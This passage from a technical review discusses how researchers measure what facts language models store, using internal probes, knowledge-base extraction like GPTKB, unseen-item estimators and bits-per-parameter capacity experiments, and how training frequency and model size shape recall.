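*Inside-Out* avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question. To train the probe, Gekhman and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the model gave when sampled with more randomness. If they had simply labelled the model's usual answers, most of the correct ones would have come from questions whose answers it knew and most of the wrong ones from ones it didn't know, so the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the subject.

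This makes the wrong answers fairly plausible, but the probe could still score answers higher just because they fit the question. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* that internal probes fail to detect errors caused by misleading associations, such as a surname that suggests the wrong nationality. BERT made this kind of error on LAMA when it predicted people's native languages from their names.

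### How much of the signal is already in the output

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most apparently hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe of the model's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. Ranking the conclusions by how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" gave 0.887, and requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

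A general tendency to say "yes" can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because raising every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. But the probe's advantage shrank with model size, from 0.076 in the 0.6B model to 0.008 in the 8B model. Gekhman and colleagues did not test models above 9 billion parameters, so their 40% gap may not hold for larger models.

Villuri and colleagues also checked whether the probe's scores depended on the logic or only on the conclusion. When they removed the premises, its AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so the conclusion alone supplied much of the signal. They then designed a task about an ant walking on a grid, in which the stated final position gave no clue to whether that position was correct. A probe given only the position scored 0.500, which is chance level. On short walks, the ordinary probe scored 0.704 and the output probabilities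 0.587, which is better evidence that the hidden states held information the output did not show.

When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the hidden states did in the 4B model. Many of the errors were unfinished sentences, which are easy to spot. This result does not refute *Inside-Out*, because short names offer fewer such clues and the tasks did not test facts. But it shows why researchers should also train a classifier on the text alone. Two other studies used such controls. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that wording alone predicts truth little better than chance on most sets of true and false statements. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that word choice and length did not explain its probe results.

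### Checking against the training data

A probe should do much worse on facts that a model cannot have stored. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. For the 7B model, a linear probe scored 80–83% on questions drawn from the training text and 61–64% on questions about later events. For the 32B model, it scored 71–78% and about 51%. The drop suggests that these probes mostly depend on what the model learned in training. However, it may be exaggerated, because the researchers kept only later questions that all three OLMo models had repeatedly failed.

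Ye and colleagues also tested subjects that appeared exactly once in the training text. The 7B model answered 54% of these four-option questions correctly, while the probe scored 84%. They conclude that the model stored many facts it failed to express. They acknowledge that the two percentages measure different things, so the 30-point difference is not the share of hidden facts. In the 32B model, accuracy rose to 68% and the probe's score stayed at 84%, which suggests that larger models express more of what they store.

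### Estimating knowledge before the model answers

A probe can also estimate how much a model knows about a subject before the model generates any text. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave models the prompt "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the name over three layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network. They trained a probe called KEEN to predict what share of questions about the subject the model would answer correctly.

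They used 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with an average of 5.3 questions each, and tested the probe on subjects left out of its training. Across six models, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.58–0.68 with accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Views of a subject's Wikipedia page had a correlation of only 0.25–0.32. A score based on about five questions is a rough measure of knowledge, so even a perfect estimate of what the model knows would not reach a correlation of 1.

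The same probe also predicted the accuracy of biographies the models wrote, with a correlation of about 0.6, although it had been trained only on short questions. When Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, the probe's estimates for those subjects rose.

KEEN estimates how well a model will answer, so it does not measure hidden knowledge. If a model has stored many facts about a subject but fails to recall them, those failures count as a lack of knowledge in the training data, and the probe learns to predict a low score.

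The same problem affects a much larger study, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026). They generated questions from Arabic Wikipedia covering 791,060 facts and asked about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight in English. From the question alone, a linear probe separated facts that a model usually got right from facts it never got right, with an AUROC of 0.89–0.95 in three models. Question length alone reached at most 0.58 and the subject's popularity 0.60.

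Aijaz and colleagues argue that the models lack most of the unknown facts, because the correct answer almost never appeared in eight samples and the probe could identify these facts as unknown. Neither result rules out that the models store the facts but fail to recall them. *Inside-Out* found correct answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples, and a probe trained to recognise failure will flag both facts that a model lacks and facts that it stores but cannot recall. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the facts may be stored but impossible to extract.

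### Using a probe on new relations

A probe that works only for the relations in its training data can't measure a model's knowledge in general. *Inside-Out* trained and tested its probe on the same four relations, so its results don't show whether the probe would work for others.

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested transfer directly by training a probe on 17 relations and testing it on an eighteenth. Its average AUROC was 0.821. But the probe predicted whether a fact, such as who coaches a team, had changed since the model's training. Its scores were almost unrelated to those of a correctness probe, which might not transfer as well.

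Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained correctness probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. They compared an ordinary probe with one that read the hidden state after a "True" or "False" label was added to the answer and predicted whether that label was right. Each answer appeared equally often with a right and a wrong label, so the second probe could not make this prediction from the answer's length or style alone.

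| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | With "True" or "False" | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | With "True" or "False" | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | With "True" or "False" | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

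The added word improved transfer in five of the six cases, but scores on PopQA remained low. The design does not completely remove shortcuts based on the answer, although Bhandari and colleagues say that it removes them. Their probes are not linear, so they could still learn, for example, that "True" is usually right after a short answer and "False" after a long one.

In other studies, results depend heavily on the probe's training data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different question sets mostly relied on different directions in the hidden states, and transferred only when those directions were similar. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on word definitions transferred better than probes trained on the locations of cities, probably because the definitions covered more topics. *Probing the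 Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU.

Probe results also depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without "not", then tested them on negated ones. In layers 4–10, the AUROC was close to zero, meaning that the probes almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes in the middle layers transferred well.

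Training probes on more varied data seems to help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth, but not to cases where a model flatters the user by agreeing with a false claim. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each.

Larger models are also easier to probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones across 37 relations. They made each false statement by swapping in an answer that was true of someone else. With a million labelled examples, AUROC rose from 0.82 for a 0.5B model to 0.94 for a 72B model. Probes on the smallest model needed about 8,200 examples to get halfway from chance to the best score predicted for its size, compared with 240 for the largest. A low score on a small model may therefore mean that the probe had too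 few training examples rather than that the model has stored few facts.

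## Estimating the total a model stores

A model's score on a chosen set of facts doesn't show how many facts it stores in total. Researchers have tried three ways to estimate that total: prompting a model to write out the facts it stores, extrapolating from how often its answers repeat, and training models on invented facts to measure how much information the parameters can hold.

### Asking a model to write out what it knows

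Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, built a database called GPTKB from statements by GPT-4o-mini. Their program prompted the model for facts about a subject, written as subject-relation-object triples. It started with the engineer Vannevar Bush, then prompted the model about each named thing in the triples, such as MIT, and repeated this with the new triples. After ten rounds, it had prompted the model about 5.8 million names, and the model had returned 101 million statements about 2.9 million of them.

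The group later ran the method on two stronger models. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results for GPT-4.1. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a revised method, GPTKB 2.0, and its results for GPT-5.1.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
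|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Subjects | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Statements that another model judged true | 31% | 75% | 93% |
| Cost | $3,500 | Over $14,000 | About $7,000 |

The totals mostly reflect when each run ended, so GPT-5.1's total, which is less than half of GPT-4o-mini's, does not show that it stores less. The researchers stopped the GPT-4o-mini run at the tenth level, and the GPT-5.1 run ended with about 600,000 of its 1.6 million subjects still unqueried. Asking different models about the same subjects is more informative. For 100 random subjects, GPT-5.1 gave a median of 47 statements per subject, GPT-5-mini 33 and GPT-5-nano 8.

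*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) tested whether a run would ever end by itself on three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. All 30 English runs with GPT-4.1-mini ended. The Babylon runs produced about 1,670 names and 11,700 statements on average.

Other models kept producing statements. After 96 hours on the topic of Babylon, Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million and DeepSeek-R1 1.2 million, most of them invented. Teuken, a small European model, got stuck on names like "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu". A model can reach any total by inventing statements, so the count is of little use until someone has checked them.

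The prompt also influences the count, because it includes guidance that a very popular subject may have 50 to 100 facts or more and a less popular one only 5 or 10. In the GPT-4o-mini run, 860,000 subjects got ten statements and 66,000 got fifty. These round numbers probably come more from the prompt than from what the model had stored.

### How many of the statements are true and distinct

To check a statement, the researchers searched the web for its subject and object and gave the top five snippets to a second model. That model rated 31% of a sample of GPT-4o-mini's statements true, 61% plausible but unconfirmed, and 8% implausible or false. The total number of true statements could therefore be from about 31 million to 93 million. The second model confirmed a larger share of statements from stronger models. On smaller sets of about 20,000 subjects, it confirmed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's statements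 and 78% of GPT-4o's.

The 93% for GPT-5.1 may be too high because the judge saw GPT-5.1's own description of each subject, which could have biased it. Without the description, three judges rated 76–84% of the statements true, although some of the drop may come from ambiguous names. A human check of 200 statements gave 94.5%.

Duplicates inflate the totals too. The first GPTKB lists the river Elbe under five names and gives slightly different lengths for it. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that duplicates make up at least 2% of the subjects in the GPT-4.1 version, but they counted only alternative names that the model had given as aliases, so the true figure is probably much higher. GPTKB 2.0 uses a model to compare each new name with similar existing ones, which reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million subjects. The comparison also separates different things that share a name, such as the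 city of Munich and the film *Munich*. It reduced the number of eurozone members listed in the database from 365 to 30, still more than the actual 21.

*GPTKB Studio* (2026), which presents a tool for building such databases on any topic, describes the knowledge a model writes out as a lower bound on what it holds. Petroni and colleagues described their LAMA scores the same way. This bound also applies only to statements that are true, distinct and not guessed, and the web check can't separate correct guesses from stored facts.

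A single run misses a lot. The ten Babylon runs in the basic setting produced similar numbers of names, but any two had only about half their names in common. Some mismatches were different spellings of the same name, but counting close matches raised the overlap to only 58%. The runs agreed least on obscure names. In GPTKB 2.0, 56% of the subjects occur only once, which also suggests that the crawl missed many others.

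### Extrapolating from single sightings

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. The more species they have caught only once, the more species they have probably missed.

The Good–Turing rule, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, makes this precise:

probability that the next draw is new ≈ n₁ / n,

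where n is the number of draws and n₁ the number of items seen exactly once. If 500 items appear once in 10,000 draws, about 5% of the probability lies on items not yet seen. To see why, set aside each draw in turn and check whether the same item appears among the others. It will be missing for exactly the 500 single sightings, so 5% of the draws were new relative to the rest.

The rule gives the probability of seeing something new, but not the number of unseen items. The 5% could consist of 500 items with a probability of 0.01% each, or 50,000 items with a probability of 0.0001% each. The sample would look much the same even if the model stored a huge number of facts that it almost never outputs.

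Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, therefore estimate something more limited: how many new items would appear if they kept asking. If they made t times as many further draws as they had already made, the expected number of new items would be

n₁t − n₂t² + n₃t³ − …,

where n₂ is the number of items seen twice, n₃ the number seen three times, and so on. The formula assumes that each item turns up at its own steady rate. If an item appears λ times on average in the first sample, the chance of missing it there and then seeing it later is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λt)). Writing this as a power series in t produces the terms above, because the chance of seeing the item exactly s times is e^(−λ) × λˢ / s!.

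Suppose 500 items appear once, 200 twice, 100 three times and none more often. Doubling the sample (t = 1) should reveal 500 − 200 + 100 = 400 new items. But for t = 100 the formula gives 98 million, because raising t to higher powers magnifies chance variation in the counts. Li and colleagues use a smoothed version, which multiplies the term for items seen s times by the probability of at least s successes in k trials, each with a 1/(t + 1) chance of success. This shrinks the later terms and removes those beyond k. They set k at 6, 8 or 10, depending on which worked best on held-out data.

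### How many theorems do models know?

Li and colleagues asked models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems, and 3,000 times to list 50 human diseases. They checked the theorems against sources such as Wikipedia and the diseases against a medical database, merged different names for the same item, and estimated the totals with t = 100. These are the results for six of the nine models, counting only theorems with the word "theorem" in their names:

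| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |

GPT-3.5 listed more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total because more of its theorems were rare. Li and colleagues consider this ranking more sensible, since GPT-4o had more training data. But the same estimates imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knows less than a sixth as many theorems as a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which is hard to believe. More likely, Claude kept listing the same famous theorems. The method seems to measure how varied a model's lists are, and even a strong model can give repetitive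 lists.

Li and colleagues tested the estimator by hiding part of each model's output and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, while the published totals extrapolate to a hundred times as many draws.

The researchers also report that the estimates level off at around t = 80. The smoothed formula levels off whatever the data, so this doesn't show that the models have run out of theorems. As t grows, the weight on a theorem seen once approaches k, so with k = 6 such a theorem can never add more than six to the total. The weight is already 5.8 at t = 100.

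The assumptions exclude a lot of knowledge. A model might state an obscure theorem when asked about its field but almost never when asked for theorems in general, so the sample would miss it. The 20 theorems in one reply are also not independent draws, because a list rarely repeats an item. The method needs items that a program can count and verify, such as names, and Li and colleagues point out that naming a theorem is different from understanding it. The estimate also depends on what counts as an item. When Li and colleagues also accepted lemmas, laws, equations and similar results, GPT-4o's estimated total doubled to 2,410.

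### Measuring capacity with invented facts

In an experiment, researchers can control which facts a model is trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A program selected each person's details at random and put them into ordinary English sentences, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The models could not have learned these facts elsewhere or inferred them.

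Because the choices are random, we can calculate how much information they contain. A choice among M equally likely values contains log₂ M bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject of study | 100 | 6.64 |
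| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The city where the person works adds no information, because the employer determines it. Allen-Zhu and Li also count the information in the names, since a model has to learn which of 160 million possible names are in use.

A model may know a fact only partly, so they calculate the bits stored from the probability it gives the right value:

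bits stored = log₂ M + log₂ P(right value).

A model scores the full 7.64 bits if it gives the right birth city a probability of 1, 6.64 bits if it gives it a probability of one half, and zero if it spreads its probability evenly over all 200 cities. The measure therefore needs no separate correction for lucky guesses. Dividing the total by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter.

The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different wordings, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models trained on no more than 1.8 bits of facts per parameter learned nearly all of them. The number of layers and their width hardly affected the result.

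Suppose a model has to learn the birthplaces of a million people, each equally likely to come from any of 200 cities. Each birthplace carries log₂(200), or about 7.64, bits of information, so the total is about 7.6 million bits. Storing that would take about 3.8 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. If half of the people came from one city and the rest were spread evenly over the other 199, the average would fall to 4.8 bits per person, because common answers contain less information, and the model would need only about 2.4 million parameters.

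### What changes the 2 bits

The figure of 2 bits per parameter applies under favourable conditions. The table shows approximate results for other conditions, some calculated from the ratios that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

| Conditions | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| The same, parameters rounded to 8 bits after training | 2 |
| The same, parameters rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
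| 1,000 times, mixture-of-experts model | 1.5 |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| 100 times, Llama or Mistral architecture | 0.8 |
| 100 times, with seven-eighths junk text | 0.05 |
| The same, with a marker on the useful text | 0.5 |

Rounding each parameter to 8 bits does no harm, so the models can use about a quarter of the physical storage for facts. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token (about 9% in this case), but it can store facts in nearly all of them. Architecture made little difference with 1,000 exposures, but the Llama and Mistral designs did worse with 100, which Allen-Zhu and Li traced to a type of layer that is harder to train.

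Junk text had by far the largest effect. It consisted of biographies drawn from 100 million other people, most of whom appeared in training at most once. Capacity for the useful facts dropped by a factor of about 20, even though each of them still appeared 100 times. Junk that repeated the same thousand people did no harm, so the damage seems to come from having many details that appear too rarely to learn. Starting every useful text with a special marker, much like putting "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia paragraph, recovered much of the lost capacity.

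A model can also store many facts, measured in bits per parameter, and still fail a closed-book test on them. To see whether models could use what they had learned, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half, much as Deeb and Roger tested unlearned models. This recovered most of the knowledge. But when the training data had only one biography of each person, repeated word for word, the models still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter and could answer almost no questions about people left out of the fine-tuning.

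### Random strings and other measures of capacity

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, report a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models of the same general type on strings of random tokens. A string of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model could predict the string well enough to compress it to 104 bits, it would have stored the other 600. As the researchers added more strings, the total stored rose to a ceiling, which they took as the model's capacity.

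The average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9%. Individual models ranged from about 2.9 to 4.2.

The two figures are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Every token in a random string counts towards the total, but only the names and details in the biographies do, even though the model also has to learn how English sentences work. It must also connect each detail to the right name in many different wordings, whereas a random string always comes in the same order. The 1.6-bit difference between 3.6 and 2 is therefore not a measure of the capacity available for language.

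The type of data can change the result even more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a test, modelled on that of Morris and colleagues, in which models that memorised random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Storage still grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The paper cites earlier studies with the same result, including one by Lu and colleagues (2024) on how language models memorise facts. The proportional growth therefore looks more dependable than any particular number of bits per parameter.

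### From capacity to real facts

Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They estimate that these texts total 20.5 billion words, so the claim holds only if the texts average less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. The average may be that low, but they did not measure it.

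Even if true, the claim describes how much a model could store if its training were devoted to those facts. A deployed model also learns grammar, many languages, programming and much else, which compete for the same parameters. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 0.002 bits per token, so it must lose nearly all the specific detail in its training text.

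It is also unclear how many bits a real fact contains. The invented facts average about 8 bits each (47.6 divided by six details), or 4 parameters per fact at 2 bits per parameter. Real facts vary much more. About 31.5% of the nationalities in the GPT-4.1 database are American, so a model that stored only the proportion of each nationality would need 1.7 more bits to record that a particular person was American. A full date of birth takes about ten times as many bits.

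Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches for GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but outside estimates put it at around 8 billion parameters. If that is right, the model has 79 parameters for each of the 101 million statements in GPTKB, about 20 times as many as for each invented fact. Much of the gap could be due to the unfinished crawl, to parameters the model needs for other abilities, or to facts it has stored but did not state, and the comparison can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

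The capacity experiments give an equally wide range of estimates. With 8 billion parameters and 8 bits per fact, a model could hold 2 billion facts if each appeared 1,000 times in clean training text, 1 billion if each appeared 100 times, and 50 million if junk made up seven-eighths of the text. The number of statements in GPTKB falls within this range, but almost any plausible count would too. To narrow the range, researchers would need to know how often real facts appear in the training text, which the next section discusses.

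## How training data and model size determine which facts are learned

By the estimates in the last section, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold between 50 million and 2 billion facts, depending mostly on how often each fact appears in clean training text. The phrase "more training data" obscures this dependence because it can mean more tokens, more different facts or more appearances of each fact.

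If each statement of a fact takes 20 tokens, a billion-token text can state 50,000 facts 1,000 times each or 50 million facts once each. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored less when each fact appeared less often, so a large enough model would probably learn nearly all of the 50,000 facts but very few of the 50 million.

### Counting how often a fact appears

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question with an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database. For the question "In which city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

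A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained only some relevant information and 40% contained nothing useful. The method also misses documents in which the linker fails to recognise a name. It can't be used to study the rarest facts, because the researchers discarded questions with no matching documents as probable linking errors.

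Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page instead. Page views are easy to collect and can be used even when a model's training text is secret. However, they measure what people read about rather than what the training text contains. They also give every fact about a subject the same count, so an actor's birthplace and first school would be treated as equally common.

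Counts of the subject alone are a poor predictor of accuracy on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy was related overall to counts of the question's subject alone or the answer alone, but this relationship disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

### What the early studies found

Kandpal and colleagues tested two families of models with public training text, BLOOM (up to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (up to 20 billion). On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 training documents were relevant to the question, and over 55% when about 10,000 were. Model size also affected accuracy. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

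This correlation could arise if questions about rare facts were harder. The researchers tested this by measuring how well people answered Natural Questions when given the relevant text. People did best on the questions with the fewest related training documents, so confusing wording is an unlikely explanation. Rare facts could still be harder to memorise for other reasons, such as unusual names.

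Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then removed every relevant document for a sample of TriviaQA questions from the training data and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, which both models mostly got wrong.

This is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers, but the experiment had limitations. The removals took out about 30% of the training text, so the second model was slightly worse in general, and no control model lost the same amount of unrelated text. (Oji and colleagues later included such a control in their Persian experiment and found that it made no difference.) The researchers also removed all the relevant documents at once, so the evidence for how much each additional document helps is still correlational.

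More web text of the same kind would probably do little to help models learn rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections of training text and found that facts common in one tended to be common in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87–0.97. The largest BLOOM model gained about 10 points for each tenfold increase in documents, so at that rate a fivefold increase would add about 7 points.

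They also estimated how large a model would have to be to learn rare facts. On questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending the line to human accuracy gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest model tested. The paper's introduction instead gives 10¹⁵. An extrapolation this long is very sensitive to small changes in the slope, and it assumes that training text and methods stay the same.

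Mallen and colleagues were more pessimistic about size. On their PopQA test, nearly all the gain from using larger models was on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, accuracy was 15% for a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion and 19% for the strongest GPT-3 model. The studies disagree partly because "rare" means something different in each. Most Natural Questions items are about well-known subjects, whereas PopQA deliberately includes obscure ones.

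Guessing may also hide some of the improvement. Mallen and colleagues found that for some relations, such as the country a place is in, models were often right regardless of the subject's popularity, probably because the answer could be guessed from the name. If lucky guesses accounted for 13 points of accuracy on the least popular questions, the usual correction for guessing would reduce 15% and 19% to 2% and 7%, making the strongest model's score about three times the other's.

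Calderon and colleagues found that recent models often encode facts about little-known subjects but fail to recall them, so even a correct count of known answers would not show what the models had stored.

### A formula for size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and topic frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which produced 8,913 references. The topics came in groups that ran from broad to narrow, such as education, girls' education, school dropout, and school dropout prevention in rural areas. They used the number of matching works in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications, as a proxy for how often training text covers a topic. The counts ranged from 8.6 million for energy to 32 for school dropout prevention in rural areas.

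The automated service SourceVerify checked each reference's title, authors, year, publisher and identifier against online catalogues. Matching details raised the reference's score and contradictions lowered it. The researchers multiplied this score by another for relevance to the topic, so a quality of 1 means a real, correctly cited and relevant work. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other authors compared its results with human ratings. Its results matched 94.4% of 301 ratings, and it never passed a fabricated reference, although it failed to confirm 17 real ones.

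The main analysis covers 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. All are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the S-shaped function that internal probes also use. It gives the following predictions:

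| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

A tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.48 to the expression in brackets, and a tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic adds 0.46. Doubling a model's size therefore helps about as much as moving to a topic with ten times as many works. A model ten times larger can do as well on one topic as the smaller model does on a topic with about 1,650 times as many works (10^(1.48/0.46)).

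The two variables explain 60% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and size alone explains 42%. Within a single model family, size explains 74–94%, but each of these fits uses only three to six models. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32, while Qwen3 8B without thinking had 0.05.

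The weakest models mostly filled in a template. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. The 236 references from Qwen3 8B had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in every topic.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, had the highest quality of the 38 models. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Either figure is tens of thousands of times smaller than Kandpal and colleagues' estimate of 10¹⁸. The tests differ too much to compare the figures directly, but such a large gap is a reason to distrust both extrapolations.

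A bigger problem is that S mixes the number of facts with their frequency, because a topic with more works has both more papers to remember and more mentions of the famous ones. Suppose a model had memorised one paper in 100 on every topic, regardless of fame. It would know about 12,000 papers on climate change, more than enough to list ten, and probably none on preventing rural dropout. The formula would then show a strong effect of frequency that did not exist. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S combines the two and that their study is correlational.

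Their citation data are better evidence that frequency itself matters. The median reference that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. Larger models seem to recall the same famous papers as small models, plus less-cited ones.

### Gaining and losing a fact during training

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learns individual facts, using 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They took partly trained versions of the open model OLMo and continued its normal training, inserting each passage ten times, once every 100 steps. Each step updates the model's parameters once, here using 2,048 pieces of text. After each step, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of sentences about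 the passage.

The probability jumped after each appearance and then declined until the next, quickly at first and then more slowly. Each doubling of the time since the last appearance erased about the same share of the gain. Exact repetition raised the probability more than paraphrases did, but the model also forgot the repeated text faster. By the end of the experiment, repetition and paraphrases had similar effects.

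The version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters gained more from each appearance of a fact than the version with 1 billion. But a model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each appearance than one that had trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues conclude that more text helps because it contains more facts and repeats them more often, not because the model starts to learn faster.

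They also suggest that a model won't learn a fact if its appearances are too far apart. Suppose the gain from one appearance disappears after 50,000 training steps. A fact that appears every 10,000 steps will become steadily more probable, while one that appears every 100,000 steps will lose each gain before it appears again, however long training lasts. The researchers inferred this limit by extending their forgetting curves and did not test it directly. It can't be a strict rule for all facts, since OLMo 2 7B scored well above chance on Ye and colleagues' questions about subjects that appeared only once in its training text.

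Early in training, a model may show no knowledge of individual facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes small models trained only on biographies of invented people. The models quickly learned which answers were common, such as the most frequent cities. Their accuracy then stayed near zero for a long time before they began to learn which city belonged to which person. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. With twice as many people and the same number of tokens, each person appears half as often, so the model takes longer to learn that the details depend on the name.

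During the plateau, the network was making progress that a test of factual knowledge would not detect. To predict a person's birthplace, it has to pass information from the name to the position just before the city, through its attention layers. The researchers recorded the attention patterns of a trained model and imposed them on a new one, which then learned without a plateau.

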